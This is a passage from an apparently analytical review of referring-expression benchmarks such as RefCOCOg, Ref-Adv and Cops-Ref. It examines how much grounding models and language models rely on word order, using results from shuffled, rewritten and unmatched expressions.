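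The last column of the table, where the nouns and adjectives keep their original order, gives some independent support. ViLBERT did better with these than with all the words shuffled, by 0.9 points on Ref-Easy, 5.5 on Ref-Hard and 7.2 on the rewritten set. It seems to benefit from the order of the content words, perhaps only from which noun comes first, and it benefits more where people need the order too.

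Ref-Hard is 16.3% of the RefCOCOg test set, so a loss of 10.3 points there amounts to 1.7 points overall. By this estimate, most of ViLBERT's overall loss from shuffling came from how strange the shuffled text was.

In the table, ViLBERT was right on 51% of the shuffled Ref-Hard expressions, while at most two of the five workers had been right on each one. The comparison is unfair to the workers, because Akula and colleagues put items in Ref-Hard when people had failed on them. Five new workers would probably do better. Still, ViLBERT can hardly have rebuilt the phrases much better than people did. It more likely benefited from some objects being targets more often than others, as CMN did when it scored 41% on RefCOCOg without any text.

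### Repairing the order before testing

Research on text alone offers a more direct way to separate the effects of odd text from those of lost information. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) scrambles sentences and then uses a program to repair them. The program cuts a scrambled sentence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new arrangement if GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rates it as more probable. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. The program never sees the original order, so whatever it restores was recoverable from the words.

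They tested BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks. In one of them, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Normal | Shuffled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (implication) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
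| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

On MNLI, BERT lost 18.2 points when the words were in random order and regained 13.9 of them after the repair. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from the form of the text rather than from missing information. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the models need word order because they were trained on ordered text, and that the order adds little information to the words themselves. Applying the same repair to RefCOCOg would replace the rough subtraction above with a measurement. The repairing model would have to work without the image, because otherwise it could look for the target.

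The repairs sometimes changed the meaning. Given a sentence about an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, the program produced a fluent one in which Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's thesis. In a referring expression, this kind of error changes the target. Such errors are less likely in short phrases. Three people compared repaired Wikipedia sentences with the originals and judged that more than half of those under 20 words had a similar or identical meaning. RefCOCOg expressions are well below that length, averaging 8.4 words.

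### Text models that keep their answers

Several groups found around 2020 that language models often give the same answers when text is scrambled. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui et al., 2020) took items that BERT and two related models had answered correctly and shuffled one sentence in each. On five two-choice tasks from GLUE, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. On a sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%. The models rejected nearly all the scrambled sentences in that task, so they could evidently register word order.

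Their more telling experiment swapped two nouns and left everything else in place, so that "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The result is still grammatical, which removes most of the concern that the models are reacting to odd text. Models that judge whether two questions mean the same kept 87% of their correct answers. Half the pairs did not match before the swap, and swapping nouns should rarely make them match. Even if the models kept all their correct answers on those pairs, they must still have called at least 74% of the matching pairs equivalent after the swap. Some swaps are harmless, as in "cats and dogs", but many change the meaning, and in those cases the models were relying on the words rather than their order.

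Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 scrambled versions of each MNLI item. When RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, had labeled the original correctly, it also labeled 71% of the scrambled versions correctly. A model that ignored word order completely would have scored 100%. The paper's most often repeated figure is that RoBERTa labeled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the items. This is weak evidence because a model choosing at random among the three labels would almost always be right at least once in 100 attempts.

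RoBERTa and the other transformers also showed signs of partly rebuilding the scrambled sentences. They more often gave the right label when a scramble happened to put words next to the kinds of words that usually surround them, such as an adjective beside a noun. Older kinds of network did not show this pattern.

Two experts labelled 200 of the scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right, where guessing would get 33%. The sample contained only scrambles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so the model's score on it was 100% by construction. This weakens the comparison that Sinha and colleagues take as a sign that the models do not process language as people do. The result does show that people often cannot rebuild a scrambled pair of full sentences, whereas they can usually find an object from eight scrambled words and a picture with boxes on it.

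### Learning from scrambled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) went further in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removing word order from a model's original training. They trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then trained it briefly on each task with normal text. On average, it scored only 3.3 points below the ordinary version. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary version.

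PAWS does require some attention to order, since a version of the model with no information about word positions scored 57%. The model must therefore have learned to use order during the brief training on normal text. Researchers also tested, without any further training, whether models could choose the verb form that fits its subject when a distracting noun was present. Shuffled training lowered accuracy on this test from 91% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model can thus do well on many benchmarks while lacking a fairly basic piece of grammar. More recently, *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn.

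This team also anticipated the reply that a model might simply unscramble its input. They point out that such a model would recover the most likely order, while syntax concerns the order someone actually used. The objection is a good one for grounding, because a system that always assumes the most likely order will pick the table in the phrase about the cake, whether or not the phrase is shuffled, and will still pick the table when someone asks for the cake on it.

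Testing whether a model can override the likely reading requires unlikely sentences in normal word order. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) used sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", made by swapping the subject and object of an ordinary sentence. They trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the internal states of BERT and GPT-2. In the early layers, the classifiers relied largely on the noun, treating a chef as a likely subject and an onion as a likely object. In the later layers, they correctly identified the roles in both the original and the swapped sentences.

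Rough word position was not enough to identify unusual roles. When the researchers moved words by no more than two places, the classifiers fell to near chance on nouns in such roles but still did well on nouns in their usual ones. Since usual roles are much more common, an average over ordinary sentences would have hidden the effect. An average over RefCOCOg could hide a similar one. These experiments do not show that BERT uses its information about roles when it answers a question, and the noun swaps of Pham and colleagues suggest that it often does not.

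### Can current models put the words back?

If a model can unscramble a phrase before it looks for the object, its accuracy on shuffled text is a poor guide to how it treats normal text. In the often-cited *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could restore sentences almost perfectly, even with all the letters within each word scrambled. This shows that a large model can repair badly damaged input on request, but it is less relevant to shuffled words because the words stayed in order, which left the sentence structure intact. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that some repair also happens without a request, because the internal representation of a letter-scrambled word moves closer to that of the original word from layer to layer.

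Restoring the order of units is harder. A scrambled sentence may have several good solutions, so Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, used 3,543 four-character fixed expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They gave twelve language models every possible wrong order of each expression. Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31%, compared with about 4% for a random choice among the 23 other orders. Asking for reasoning first usually helped, sometimes a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 20% to 62%, and a Qwen3-VL model that also takes images went from 31% to 48%.

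Kang and colleagues also observed that models often explained an expression's meaning correctly but failed to restore its order. A model can therefore also get the right idea from shuffled words without rebuilding the phrase. Idioms probably exaggerate this effect, since a model can recognize a famous expression from its parts. The restoration rate was just 6% for Korean expressions, whose written syllables carry less meaning on their own than Chinese characters, and 25% for simplified Chinese.

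Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, used ordinary English sentences and much weaker models. They took versions of GPT-2 that had seen only scrambled English and trained them on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and normal sentences. On spoken sentences of about 12 words, the models restored 23% exactly. They got about half of the grammatical relations right, compared with 18% that survive in the scrambled text by chance. On book sentences averaging 47 words, the models restored almost none exactly, but they still produced fluent, plausible sentences.

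Models trained on normal text from the start should do better, and RefCOCOg expressions are shorter than either kind of sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B therefore quite plausibly rebuilds many shuffled expressions well enough to find the target, though no result here measures how often it does.

Shuffled words can suffice even when a reader can't rebuild the original order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models received worked solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with all the words in random order. The models still reached between 62% and 90% accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. A long solution would be hard to reassemble from its shuffled words, but they probably still include the final number, perhaps several times, so a model could pick out a prominent number without following the argument.

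Something similar holds for image search. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested models that match text to images and found that shuffling a query's keywords changed the results less than reducing the query to keywords or nouns did. They shuffled only these reduced queries because they thought shuffling would break the grammar of full sentences, so the finding doesn't cover word order in full sentences.

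### When surviving a shuffle counts against syntax

The significance of a small loss on shuffled expressions depends first on whether the system could have restored the original word order. CMN and MAttNet learned to ground expressions from some 80,000 RefCOCOg phrases. They may have learned that tables are targets more often than the cakes on them, but there is little reason to think that they restored sentences. Their test-time losses of about 3 points can therefore be taken as evidence that they rely little on word order. A multimodal language model may be able to restore a short phrase, so the same loss would be much weaker evidence of how it reads normal expressions.

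What a correct answer after shuffling shows depends as much on the phrase as on the system. With "A blue snowboard", a correct answer is uninformative because a reader with perfect command of syntax would also give it. The same is true of the phrase about the table and the cake, because a good reader can restore the original order. Only a phrase like "The blue bike behind the red car" can distinguish a word matcher from a competent reader, who has to guess between the bike and the car once the words are shuffled. A system that keeps choosing correctly on many such shuffled phrases must be using something other than word order, such as which objects the dataset's authors tended to select.

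Even then, the result applies to shuffled text, and a model could process normal text quite differently. A fluent rewrite, such as "the red car behind the blue bike", avoids this problem. If a model returns the same box for the original phrase and the rewrite, neither its ability to unscramble words nor the oddness of the text can explain the failure.

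## The 2020 test set of rewritten expressions

Akula and colleagues built Ref-Adv (2020) from Ref-Hard, the RefCOCOg expressions that most people could not resolve from shuffled words. They paid workers to rewrite these expressions to describe a different object in the same image while reusing words from the original, which produced rewrites like "the red car behind the blue bike".

### From wrong guesses to new targets

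For each Ref-Hard expression, the new target to describe was the wrong object that people in the human study had picked most often. For example, if most workers who saw the scrambled words of "A chair with a purse hanging from it" clicked on the purse, the purse would become the new target.

Three workers each wrote an expression for the new target, with instructions to keep at least three nouns or adjectives from the original. One wrote "The purse which is hanging from a chair". Three other workers then read each new expression in normal order and picked a box. Akula and colleagues kept an expression if at least two of the three found the target.

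This produced 3,704 expressions on 976 images. They average 11.4 words, compared with 10.2 in Ref-Hard. If each of the 1,568 Ref-Hard items supplied one new target, the writers wrote 4,704 expressions and the checkers rejected 1,000 of them, about a fifth.

Some ambiguous expressions could have passed this check. If a description fits two boxes equally well and the checkers guess, at least two of three will pick the intended box half the time. But the set probably contains few such expressions. When workers tried a sample of 100 finished expressions, at least two of three found the target for 96 of them. This is about the same as for Ref-Hard, so people find the rewrites no harder than the originals.

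The new targets came from people's mistakes, and no model was used to build the test set, so the procedure did not single out any of the systems tested later. By contrast, researchers sometimes build adversarial test sets from items that a particular model got wrong, which guarantees that model a low score.

### What the writers changed

Akula and colleagues print eleven pairs of original and rewritten expressions. Seven of them show the range of edits:

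| Original | Rewritten | Change in the words used |
|---|---|---|
| "The blue bike behind the red car" | "The red car behind the blue bike" | None |
| "A green couch across from a white couch" | "A white couch across from a green couch" | None |
| "A chair with a purse hanging from it" | "The purse which is hanging from a chair" | A few function words |
| "pastry on the plate next to a blue fork" | The blue fork, now described as "next to the pastry plate" | "on" removed |
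| "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree" | "The giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree" | "not" and a few function words added |
| "A man holding a cake that is not wearing a tie" | "The man holding a cake that is wearing a tie" | "not" removed |
| "A wooden boat carries 5 boys with skis" | "A pair of skis in the boat" | The boys are gone |

Only three of the eleven pairs are exact reorderings: the bike and car, the two couches, and a longer pair about two women in different clothes. Four others, including the glass and the cup, change only function words. The full set therefore mixes several kinds of edit, but these eleven pairs were chosen for illustration and cannot show how common each kind is.

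The pairs with "not" hardly test word order. In the giraffe expression, the main words stay in the same order, and the added "not" changes the target. A person who saw those words scrambled could still work out that one giraffe is eating and that the phrase refers to the other one. A model that fails on these pairs has a weakness in handling negation rather than word order.

The boat pair is even looser. The original mentions a boat, boys and skis, and the rewrite mentions only skis and a boat. A model that matched words could shift toward the skis simply because fewer words now refer to other objects. The writers evidently had some freedom, because this rewrite keeps only two of the original nouns and adjectives. The chair expression has only two to begin with, so its rewrite could not have kept three.

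Many of the pairs also need very little syntax. The first noun alone is enough for five of the eleven: the glass and the cup, the chair and the purse, the bike and the car, the pastry and the fork, and the bus and the crowd. A system that also uses the words describing the first noun can handle the two couches and the two women, for a total of seven. A high score on Ref-Adv (2020) is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the relations between objects.

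### The 12 to 23 points

Akula and colleagues trained the four systems on RefCOCOg and had them choose among annotated boxes. In this table, "Test" is the whole RefCOCOg test set, and the last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| System | Test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) | Test minus Hard | Hard minus Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8% | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% | 11.3 | 11.6 |
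| CMN | 69.4% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| MAttNet | 78.5% | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| ViLBERT | 83.6% | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 11.6 | 1.1 |

(GroundNet's scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard imply 65.0% on the whole test set, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

The paper concludes that true progress on the task is at least 12 to 23 points behind the established progress. These numbers are the smallest and largest gaps between Test and Ref-Adv, rounded down from 12.7 points for ViLBERT and 23.9 for MAttNet.

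Those gaps combine the effect of the rewriting with the difficulty of the original Ref-Hard expressions, on which a system may already do badly. The effect of the rewriting alone is the difference between a system's scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv. Akula and colleagues designed the set with this comparison in mind. They hoped that a model that ignores syntax would do worse on Ref-Adv, even if biases in the training data had helped it on Ref-Hard.

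By that comparison, ViLBERT lost only 1.1 points to the rewriting. The other 11.6 points of its shortfall already appeared on Ref-Hard, so about nine tenths of the gap comes from the choice of items. For GroundNet and MAttNet, item choice and rewriting contribute almost equally, while for CMN nearly all of the gap comes from the rewriting.

The three systems with components for handling structure therefore lost between 11 and 19 points when the wording was rearranged, while the pretrained transformer, which has no such component, lost almost nothing. CMN scored about the same on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard, even though people need the word order for many Ref-Hard items. Its success on Ref-Hard probably depended a good deal on which objects RefCOCOg tends to use as targets, since shuffling had lowered its score on the whole test set by only 3 points, and its score fell below 50% when the same kinds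 of words described another object.

Akula and colleagues suggest that GroundNet also does worse because its external parser produces rigid structures that do not always match the spatial relations in the image. Some of the rewrites, such as "The crowd that the bus is in the middle of", would be hard for any parser.

ViLBERT's small loss makes it unlikely that the model's correct answers on Ref-Hard came mostly from a preference for the original targets, since such a preference would have caused many errors on the rewrites. The small loss does not show that ViLBERT handles syntax well. It still failed on 28% of Ref-Hard, possibly because of trouble with syntax, longer expressions or less familiar objects.

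The figure of 12 to 23 points therefore holds for expressions where people need the word order. It does not measure how much of the ordinary test score comes from shortcuts or, at least for the best of the four systems, how much rewriting lowers accuracy.

### How often a system got both versions right

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a system solves both an original expression and its rewrite, but the published scores limit the possible range. A system that is right on a share *h* of the originals and a share *a* of the rewrites must be right on both in at least *h* + *a* − 1 of the pairs. For ViLBERT, this minimum is 0.720 + 0.709 − 1 ≈ 0.43. The maximum is its accuracy on the rewrites, 0.709, so ViLBERT solves both expressions in 43% to 71% of the pairs.

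MAttNet must have solved at least about 21% of the pairs completely, and CMN at least about 18%. GroundNet's two scores add up to less than 100%, so it may not have solved any pair completely. These limits are approximate because some original expressions have more surviving rewrites than others.

If two expressions use the same words in a different order, a system that ignores word order can be right on only one of them, so its scores on the two versions could not add up to more than 100%. CMN's scores add up to 118%, so either it used word order on some of these items, or the words that writers added and removed helped it.

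ViLBERT's scores on shuffled text show roughly how much the changed words helped the model. Its scores on the shuffled samples from Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv add up to 101.3%, almost the limit for exact reorderings, compared with about 143% on normal text. Without word order, ViLBERT apparently could barely tell a rewrite from its original, even though many of the rewrites were not exact reorderings. However, if ViLBERT sometimes chose a third object, those errors would lower the sum and could hide some help from the changed words.

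### New targets and shared images

Rewriting changes the target as well as the wording, and some of the new targets may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to syntax. RefCOCOg's collectors had rules about the target's size and the number of similar objects in the image, but Akula and colleagues mention no such rules for the new targets. For example, a purse hanging from a chair may be small, and it may be the only purse in the image.

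Systems trained on RefCOCOg can learn to rule out objects that are rarely targets, as CMN probably did when it received no text. This helps on the original test set. If the rewritten expressions refer to those objects, though, a system that relies too heavily on which objects are usually targets would lose accuracy even if it interpreted every phrase correctly.

The published category counts seem to be evidence against this. They cover twelve broad groups of targets, such as furniture, food and vehicles, and the shares in Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv differ by at most 0.2 percentage points in every group. People make up 20.9% of one set and 21.0% of the other. The shares are surprisingly close given that every target changed. Perhaps most new targets belonged to the same group as the originals, as with the two couches, or the bike and the car. The counts might also describe the original targets by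 mistake. In any case, they do not show whether the new targets were smaller or were the only objects of their type in the image.

The method of choosing new targets could also have made the rewrites easier. The new target is the object that people most often guessed from the shuffled words. A model that guessed from vocabulary and common sense, as people do, would tend to pick that object for both the original and the rewritten expression. It would then fail on Ref-Hard and do well on Ref-Adv without using word order. ViLBERT does not seem to have had this advantage, since its shuffled scores on the two sets were almost equal, but a newer model with more knowledge of the world might have it.

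It would help to know how often each system returned the original target when given a rewrite. Akula and colleagues give an example in which a model returns the pastry for both the pastry phrase and the fork phrase, but they do not report how common this error was. If MAttNet returned the original target in most of its errors on the rewrites, it was either ignoring the new wording or misled by its expectations about targets. Errors spread over other objects would suggest a different cause, such as trouble with longer expressions.

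The set also contains less independent evidence than 3,704 unrelated expressions would, because there are nearly four expressions per image, and up to three of them may describe the same object in much the same words. The standard error of ViLBERT's score would be about 0.7 points if all the outcomes were independent, and about 1.5 points if ViLBERT got all the expressions for an image right or wrong together. Its loss of 1.1 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of 3 or 4 points. The losses of the other three systems are far too large to be sampling error.

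### Later models

Several later papers use the set, mostly to test systems that translate an expression into a small program. Cai, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *NAVER*, report the widest range of results. Their system, NAVER, turns the expression into logical rules and checks them against detected objects. They compared it with detectors that accept free text as a query:

| Model | Trained on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Adv (2020) | Difference in points |
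|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-L | No | 54.6% | 55.7% | +1.1 |
| Grounding DINO-T | No | 60.6% | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| Grounding DINO-B | Yes | 80.3% | 78.0% | −2.3 |
| SimVG | Yes | 88.9% | 74.4% | −14.5 |
| Florence-2-L | Yes | 90.9% | 71.8% | −19.1 |
| NAVER, using Florence-2-L | Its detector was | 91.6% | 75.4% | −16.2 |

All these models draw or detect their own boxes, whereas the four 2020 systems chose from annotated ones, so their scores are not directly comparable. Florence-2-L may have lost some points because small new targets are hard to box accurately. Even so, it is suggestive that Florence-2-L beats ViLBERT by 7 points on RefCOCOg, despite the harder task, but by less than 1 point on the rewrites.

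The two detectors that were not trained on the RefCOCO datasets scored the same on both sets. The gap may partly measure how closely a model has adapted to RefCOCOg's usual targets. Alternatively, these detectors may have been too weak to show a difference, because they already failed on at least about 40% of the ordinary test items. Scores on Ref-Hard would help separate the effect of rewriting from the difficulty of the source items, but Cai and colleagues do not report any.

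In tests of NAVER with some of its parts switched off, adding the logical reasoning to a version that could retry failed steps raised accuracy by 5.0 points on Ref-Adv and 5.7 on RefCOCOg. If the rewrites depended much more on structure than the ordinary expressions do, explicit reasoning about structure should help more on the rewrites.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested multimodal language models in *NePTune*. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 81.1%. Their own program-writing system, also called NePTune, raised InternVL2.5-8B's score to 78.1% but left Qwen2-VL-7B's practically unchanged at 80.9%. Qwen2-VL-7B is about 10 points ahead of ViLBERT, even though it has to produce its own boxes. It is still well below the 96% that people reached on the sample of 100, although the human figure is a majority vote over annotated boxes.

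Differences of a few points between these papers mean little, because scores for the same model can differ by much more. Kamali and Kordjamshidi list Grounding DINO-B at 60.9%, while Cai and colleagues list it at 78.0%. The *NePTune* paper also gives two scores for another model, Ovis1.6-9B, with 30.7% in one table and 58.5% in another. One version of NAVER is listed at 87.3%, the highest score in either paper, with an average overlap with the true boxes of 74.2%. The detector inside that version had nearly the same average overlap, 73.1%, but an accuracy of 78.0%, so the 87.3% is probably an error.

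A low score for a program-writing system may also reflect errors in its code rather than misread syntax. In a test on 500 Ref-Adv expressions, Kamali and Kordjamshidi found that programs from ViperGPT, an earlier system of this kind, ran without errors only 49% of the time.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, also used the set and report that their system outperformed earlier program-writing ones. They describe the set as a test of whether models use syntactic structure instead of lexical cues, and most later users understand it the same way. A single score on Ref-Adv (2020) only partly supports that reading, because the set mixes different kinds of edits and changes the targets.

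Scores on the unrelated Ref-Adv (2026) do not belong in this comparison. Dong and colleagues report 58.3% on it for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but that does not mean the model is worse at grounding than the older and much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Contrast sets and a test of word order alone

Akula and colleagues call Ref-Adv a contrast set, a term they take from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. People make a contrast set by slightly editing existing test items so that the right answer changes. A model's decision boundary separates the inputs to which it gives one answer from those to which it gives another. A correct answer to one item reveals little about where that boundary is. If the model also answers an edited version correctly, the boundary must pass between the two, as it should.

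Gardner and colleagues worked on language tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and had the researchers behind each dataset write the edits. Akula's group used crowdworkers, which made it practical to collect thousands of expressions but gave less control over each edit. They also edited only Ref-Hard items, so Ref-Adv scores should be compared with Ref-Hard scores rather than with scores on the whole RefCOCOg test set.

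A contrast set can use any small edit that changes the answer, so it does not necessarily isolate word order. A test of word order alone would need pairs of expressions that contain exactly the same words, including articles and prepositions, but pick out different objects in the same image. It should give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A system that ignores word order would then score zero, even if it favored one of the two objects, because that object would be wrong for one of the expressions.

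Such pairs are hard to find. If the blue bike is behind the red car, "The red car behind the blue bike" is not true of the same two objects from the same viewpoint. It could be true if the picture contains another bike or the writer had a different viewpoint in mind. The checkers accepted the expression, but they could have found its target from the words "red car" alone. Relations that work in both directions, such as "next to" and "across from", avoid this problem, but they only require a system to notice which object is mentioned first.

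To test more than that, the two expressions should begin with the same noun and differ later. "The cup next to the red plate with the white spoon" and "the cup next to the white plate with the red spoon" use the same words, and both refer to a cup. A system has to match each colour to the right object to choose between the cups. The image would need two cups, two plates and two spoons in the right colours and positions, and few COCO photographs are likely to contain this.

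## Test sets built around look-alike objects and swapped phrases

Such pairs are hard to find in ordinary photographs, so researchers have also changed what surrounds the target. Some generate scenes by computer, some make the system search extra photographs, and some look for photographs in which a second object almost fits the description. Others keep the photograph and change the expression so that it describes nothing in the image.

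### Scenes drawn by computer

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses existing computer-drawn scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, colour, size and material. A program generated ten expressions for each scene, such as "The green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". Because the program has the position and properties of every object, it can also compute which objects an expression refers to.

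The program they started from gave too many lexical cues. It mentioned each of the four properties with a 50% chance, so most descriptions included several properties and few objects matched them all. Liu and colleagues found that a system could then easily pick the target from the properties alone. Their version counts how many objects match each combination of properties, picks one of these counts at random, and then picks a combination with that count. This makes vague descriptions such as "the metal thing" more common, so a system has to use the rest of the expression to narrow the choice.

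MAttNet, the system with separate modules for appearance, location and relationships, chose the right box for 60.9% of the expressions that name a single object. On RefCOCOg it had reached 78.5%. Its accuracy depended on the type of expression:

| Type of expression | MAttNet |
|---|---|
| No relation to another object | 56.6% |
| One spatial relation | 62.3% |
| Two spatial relations | 63.4% |
| Three spatial relations | 62.4% |
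| Same property as another object | 45.4% |

Spatial relations did not make the task harder for MAttNet. One reason may be that the expressions without relations include some with ordinals, such as "The second sphere from left", which every system did poorly on. For one system that marks pixels instead of choosing a box, the average overlap with the target was 0.91 for expressions without an ordinal and 0.27 for those with one. The number of relations in an expression therefore doesn't reliably predict its difficulty.

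The bottom row is more informative because an expression like "The large block(s) that have the same color as the metal sphere" contains no colour word. A model that only matches words therefore has no cue for the target's colour. MAttNet scored 18 points lower on these expressions than on those with two spatial relations, which are about as long. Liu and colleagues think this is because comparing properties requires information from the whole scene, but the missing word cue could also explain part of the gap.

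### Edits that bring in new words

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Context*, made CC-Ref+, a contrast set for these synthetic scenes. They sampled 500 expressions: 100 with one spatial relation, 100 with two, 200 with three or more, and 100 that compare properties. They edited each expression by hand so that its target changed. Two annotators checked the new targets, and the team replaced any item the annotators disagreed on.

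In one CC-Ref+ edit, "first one of the tiny rubber thing from left" became "first one of the tiny metallic thing from right". Others changed "brown" to "cyan" or "either … or" to "and". Nearly all of these edits introduce new words, whereas Ref-Adv (2020) required rewrites to reuse the original words. A system that ignores word order can still detect that "rubber" has become "metallic". CC-Ref+ therefore tests whether a system takes account of every word, including small ones like "left" and "second", but it is a weak test of syntax.

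Earlier systems lost more than 10 points on the edited expressions, while a new system by Akula and colleagues, in which each module can draw on the surrounding words, lost less than 5. With 500 expressions, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so the new system's loss could be close to zero, but the earlier systems' losses are too large to be chance. Changing a colour barely lowered any system's score. Changing other properties, such as shape or visibility, lowered the main comparison system's score by up to 15 points.

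### Extra photographs to search

*Cops-Ref* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) returned to real photographs, using a collection that comes with scene graphs, which list the objects in each image with their attributes and relations. A program turned these graphs into expressions that average 14.4 words, such as "The white fence near the building and behind the walking woman". The program could combine six patterns: a chain of relations, "and", "or", position in a row, a shared property, and negation.

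A system may not need every part of a long expression. Chen and colleagues describe a cat "on the left that is sleeping and resting on the white towel", but in that photograph "the cat on the left" would be enough. They therefore made systems search twelve other photographs along with the right one. Of these twelve, three contain no cats, three contain cats, three contain cats with the same attributes, and three contain all the kinds of object mentioned, but in different relations. On average, the system has to choose from 262.5 boxes, 20.3 of which hold an object of the target's category.

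To test for shortcuts, the researchers used GroundeR, a simple early system that processes text with a recurrent network. They trained versions of it on normal expressions, on shuffled ones, on nouns and adjectives only, and on no text. None of the training data included the extra photographs. The last column shows the result of the calculation used earlier for the language models, with the no-text score as the baseline.

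| Photographs searched | Normal | Shuffled | Nouns and adjectives | No text | Language gain kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 75.7% | 58.5% | 68.8% | 27.1% | 65% |
| Plus three without the target's category | 60.2% | 41.8% | 53.1% | 7.7% | 65% |
| Plus three with the category | 38.5% | 28.6% | 32.6% | 7.9% | 68% |
| Plus three with the category and attributes | 35.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 8.0% | 69% |
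| Plus three with all the objects, related differently | 38.9% | 27.6% | 32.7% | 8.0% | 63% |
| Plus all twelve | 19.1% | 13.1% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 64% |

With all twelve extra photographs, GroundeR's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 19.1%, and the version trained on shuffled text reached only 13.1%. Chen and colleagues compare this 31% relative loss from shuffling with the 4% that CMN lost on RefCOCOg, and conclude that syntax and relations matter more in their dataset.

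The conclusion seems right, but the extra photographs are not the reason. Shuffling lowered GroundeR's score by 23% even when it searched only the right photograph. Once the no-text score is subtracted, GroundeR kept 65% of its gain from language after shuffling without the extra photographs and 64% with all of them. CMN kept about 90% on RefCOCOg. The difference must come from the expressions or from GroundeR itself, which nobody in this comparison ran on RefCOCOg.

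The templates are a likely cause because they put the target's noun first, so a system can use word order to pick the target from several nouns. When the words about the fence, the building and the woman are scrambled, any of the three could be the target. Shuffling can therefore greatly reduce a system's accuracy even if the only syntax it has learned is to look for the first noun.

The extra photographs made the words for relations more important. Given only the nouns and adjectives, in their original order, GroundeR kept 86% of its language gain on the single photograph and 77% on all thirteen.

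But the photographs chosen to test relations were no harder than those that merely contained the right category. GroundeR scored 38.9% with the relation photographs and 38.5% with the category photographs, and MAttNet scored 45.8% and 45.2%. If these systems had been matching the towel as well as the cat, they should have made more errors with photographs that had both than with those that had just a cat. They apparently made little use of the second object, much as CMN rarely found the saucer when it found the cup.

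### Expressions that fit nothing

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) later used the same scene graphs to build *FineCops-Ref*, a dataset that tests whether systems notice when an expression has no target. They filled templates from the graphs, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reword the results, and had people filter the test set. This left 9,605 expressions with a target. In 5,730 of them, about 60%, the target is the only object of its category in the image, so the noun alone is enough to identify it.

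They then altered expressions to make 9,814 that should match nothing in the photograph. Some edits replace an object, attribute or relation with another. Others swap two objects or two attributes, so that "the red cup next to the white plate" would become "the white cup next to the red plate". GPT-3.5 or a similar model then reworded the swapped versions, so they do not always use the same words as the originals.

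To choose an object, a system only has to rank the right one above the others, but to reject an expression, it has to judge whether the best match is good enough. When nothing in the image matches "the white cup next to the red plate", a system could interpret the phrase correctly and still box a red cup as the closest match. Every expression in RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg has a target, so training on them never teaches a system to return nothing.

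Several results suggest that this habit explains many failures. In *New Dataset and Methods for Fine-Grained Compositional Referring Expression Comprehension*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the work and gave multimodal language models a list of candidate boxes plus a "None" option. Qwen2-VL-7B chose "None" for only 5.2% of the items without a target, and InternVL2.5-8B for 11.8%. After brief training on 12,500 examples, a fifth of them without a target, the rates rose to 27.1% and 58.6%. Both models also became more accurate on items that had a target.

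Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *GroundingME* that newer models also rarely reject incorrect descriptions. Their benchmark includes 201 descriptions with a deliberate error. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, most of the 25 models rejected none of them, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 7%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg with altered expressions mixed in raised its rejection rate from 0% to as much as 27.9%, but its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower.

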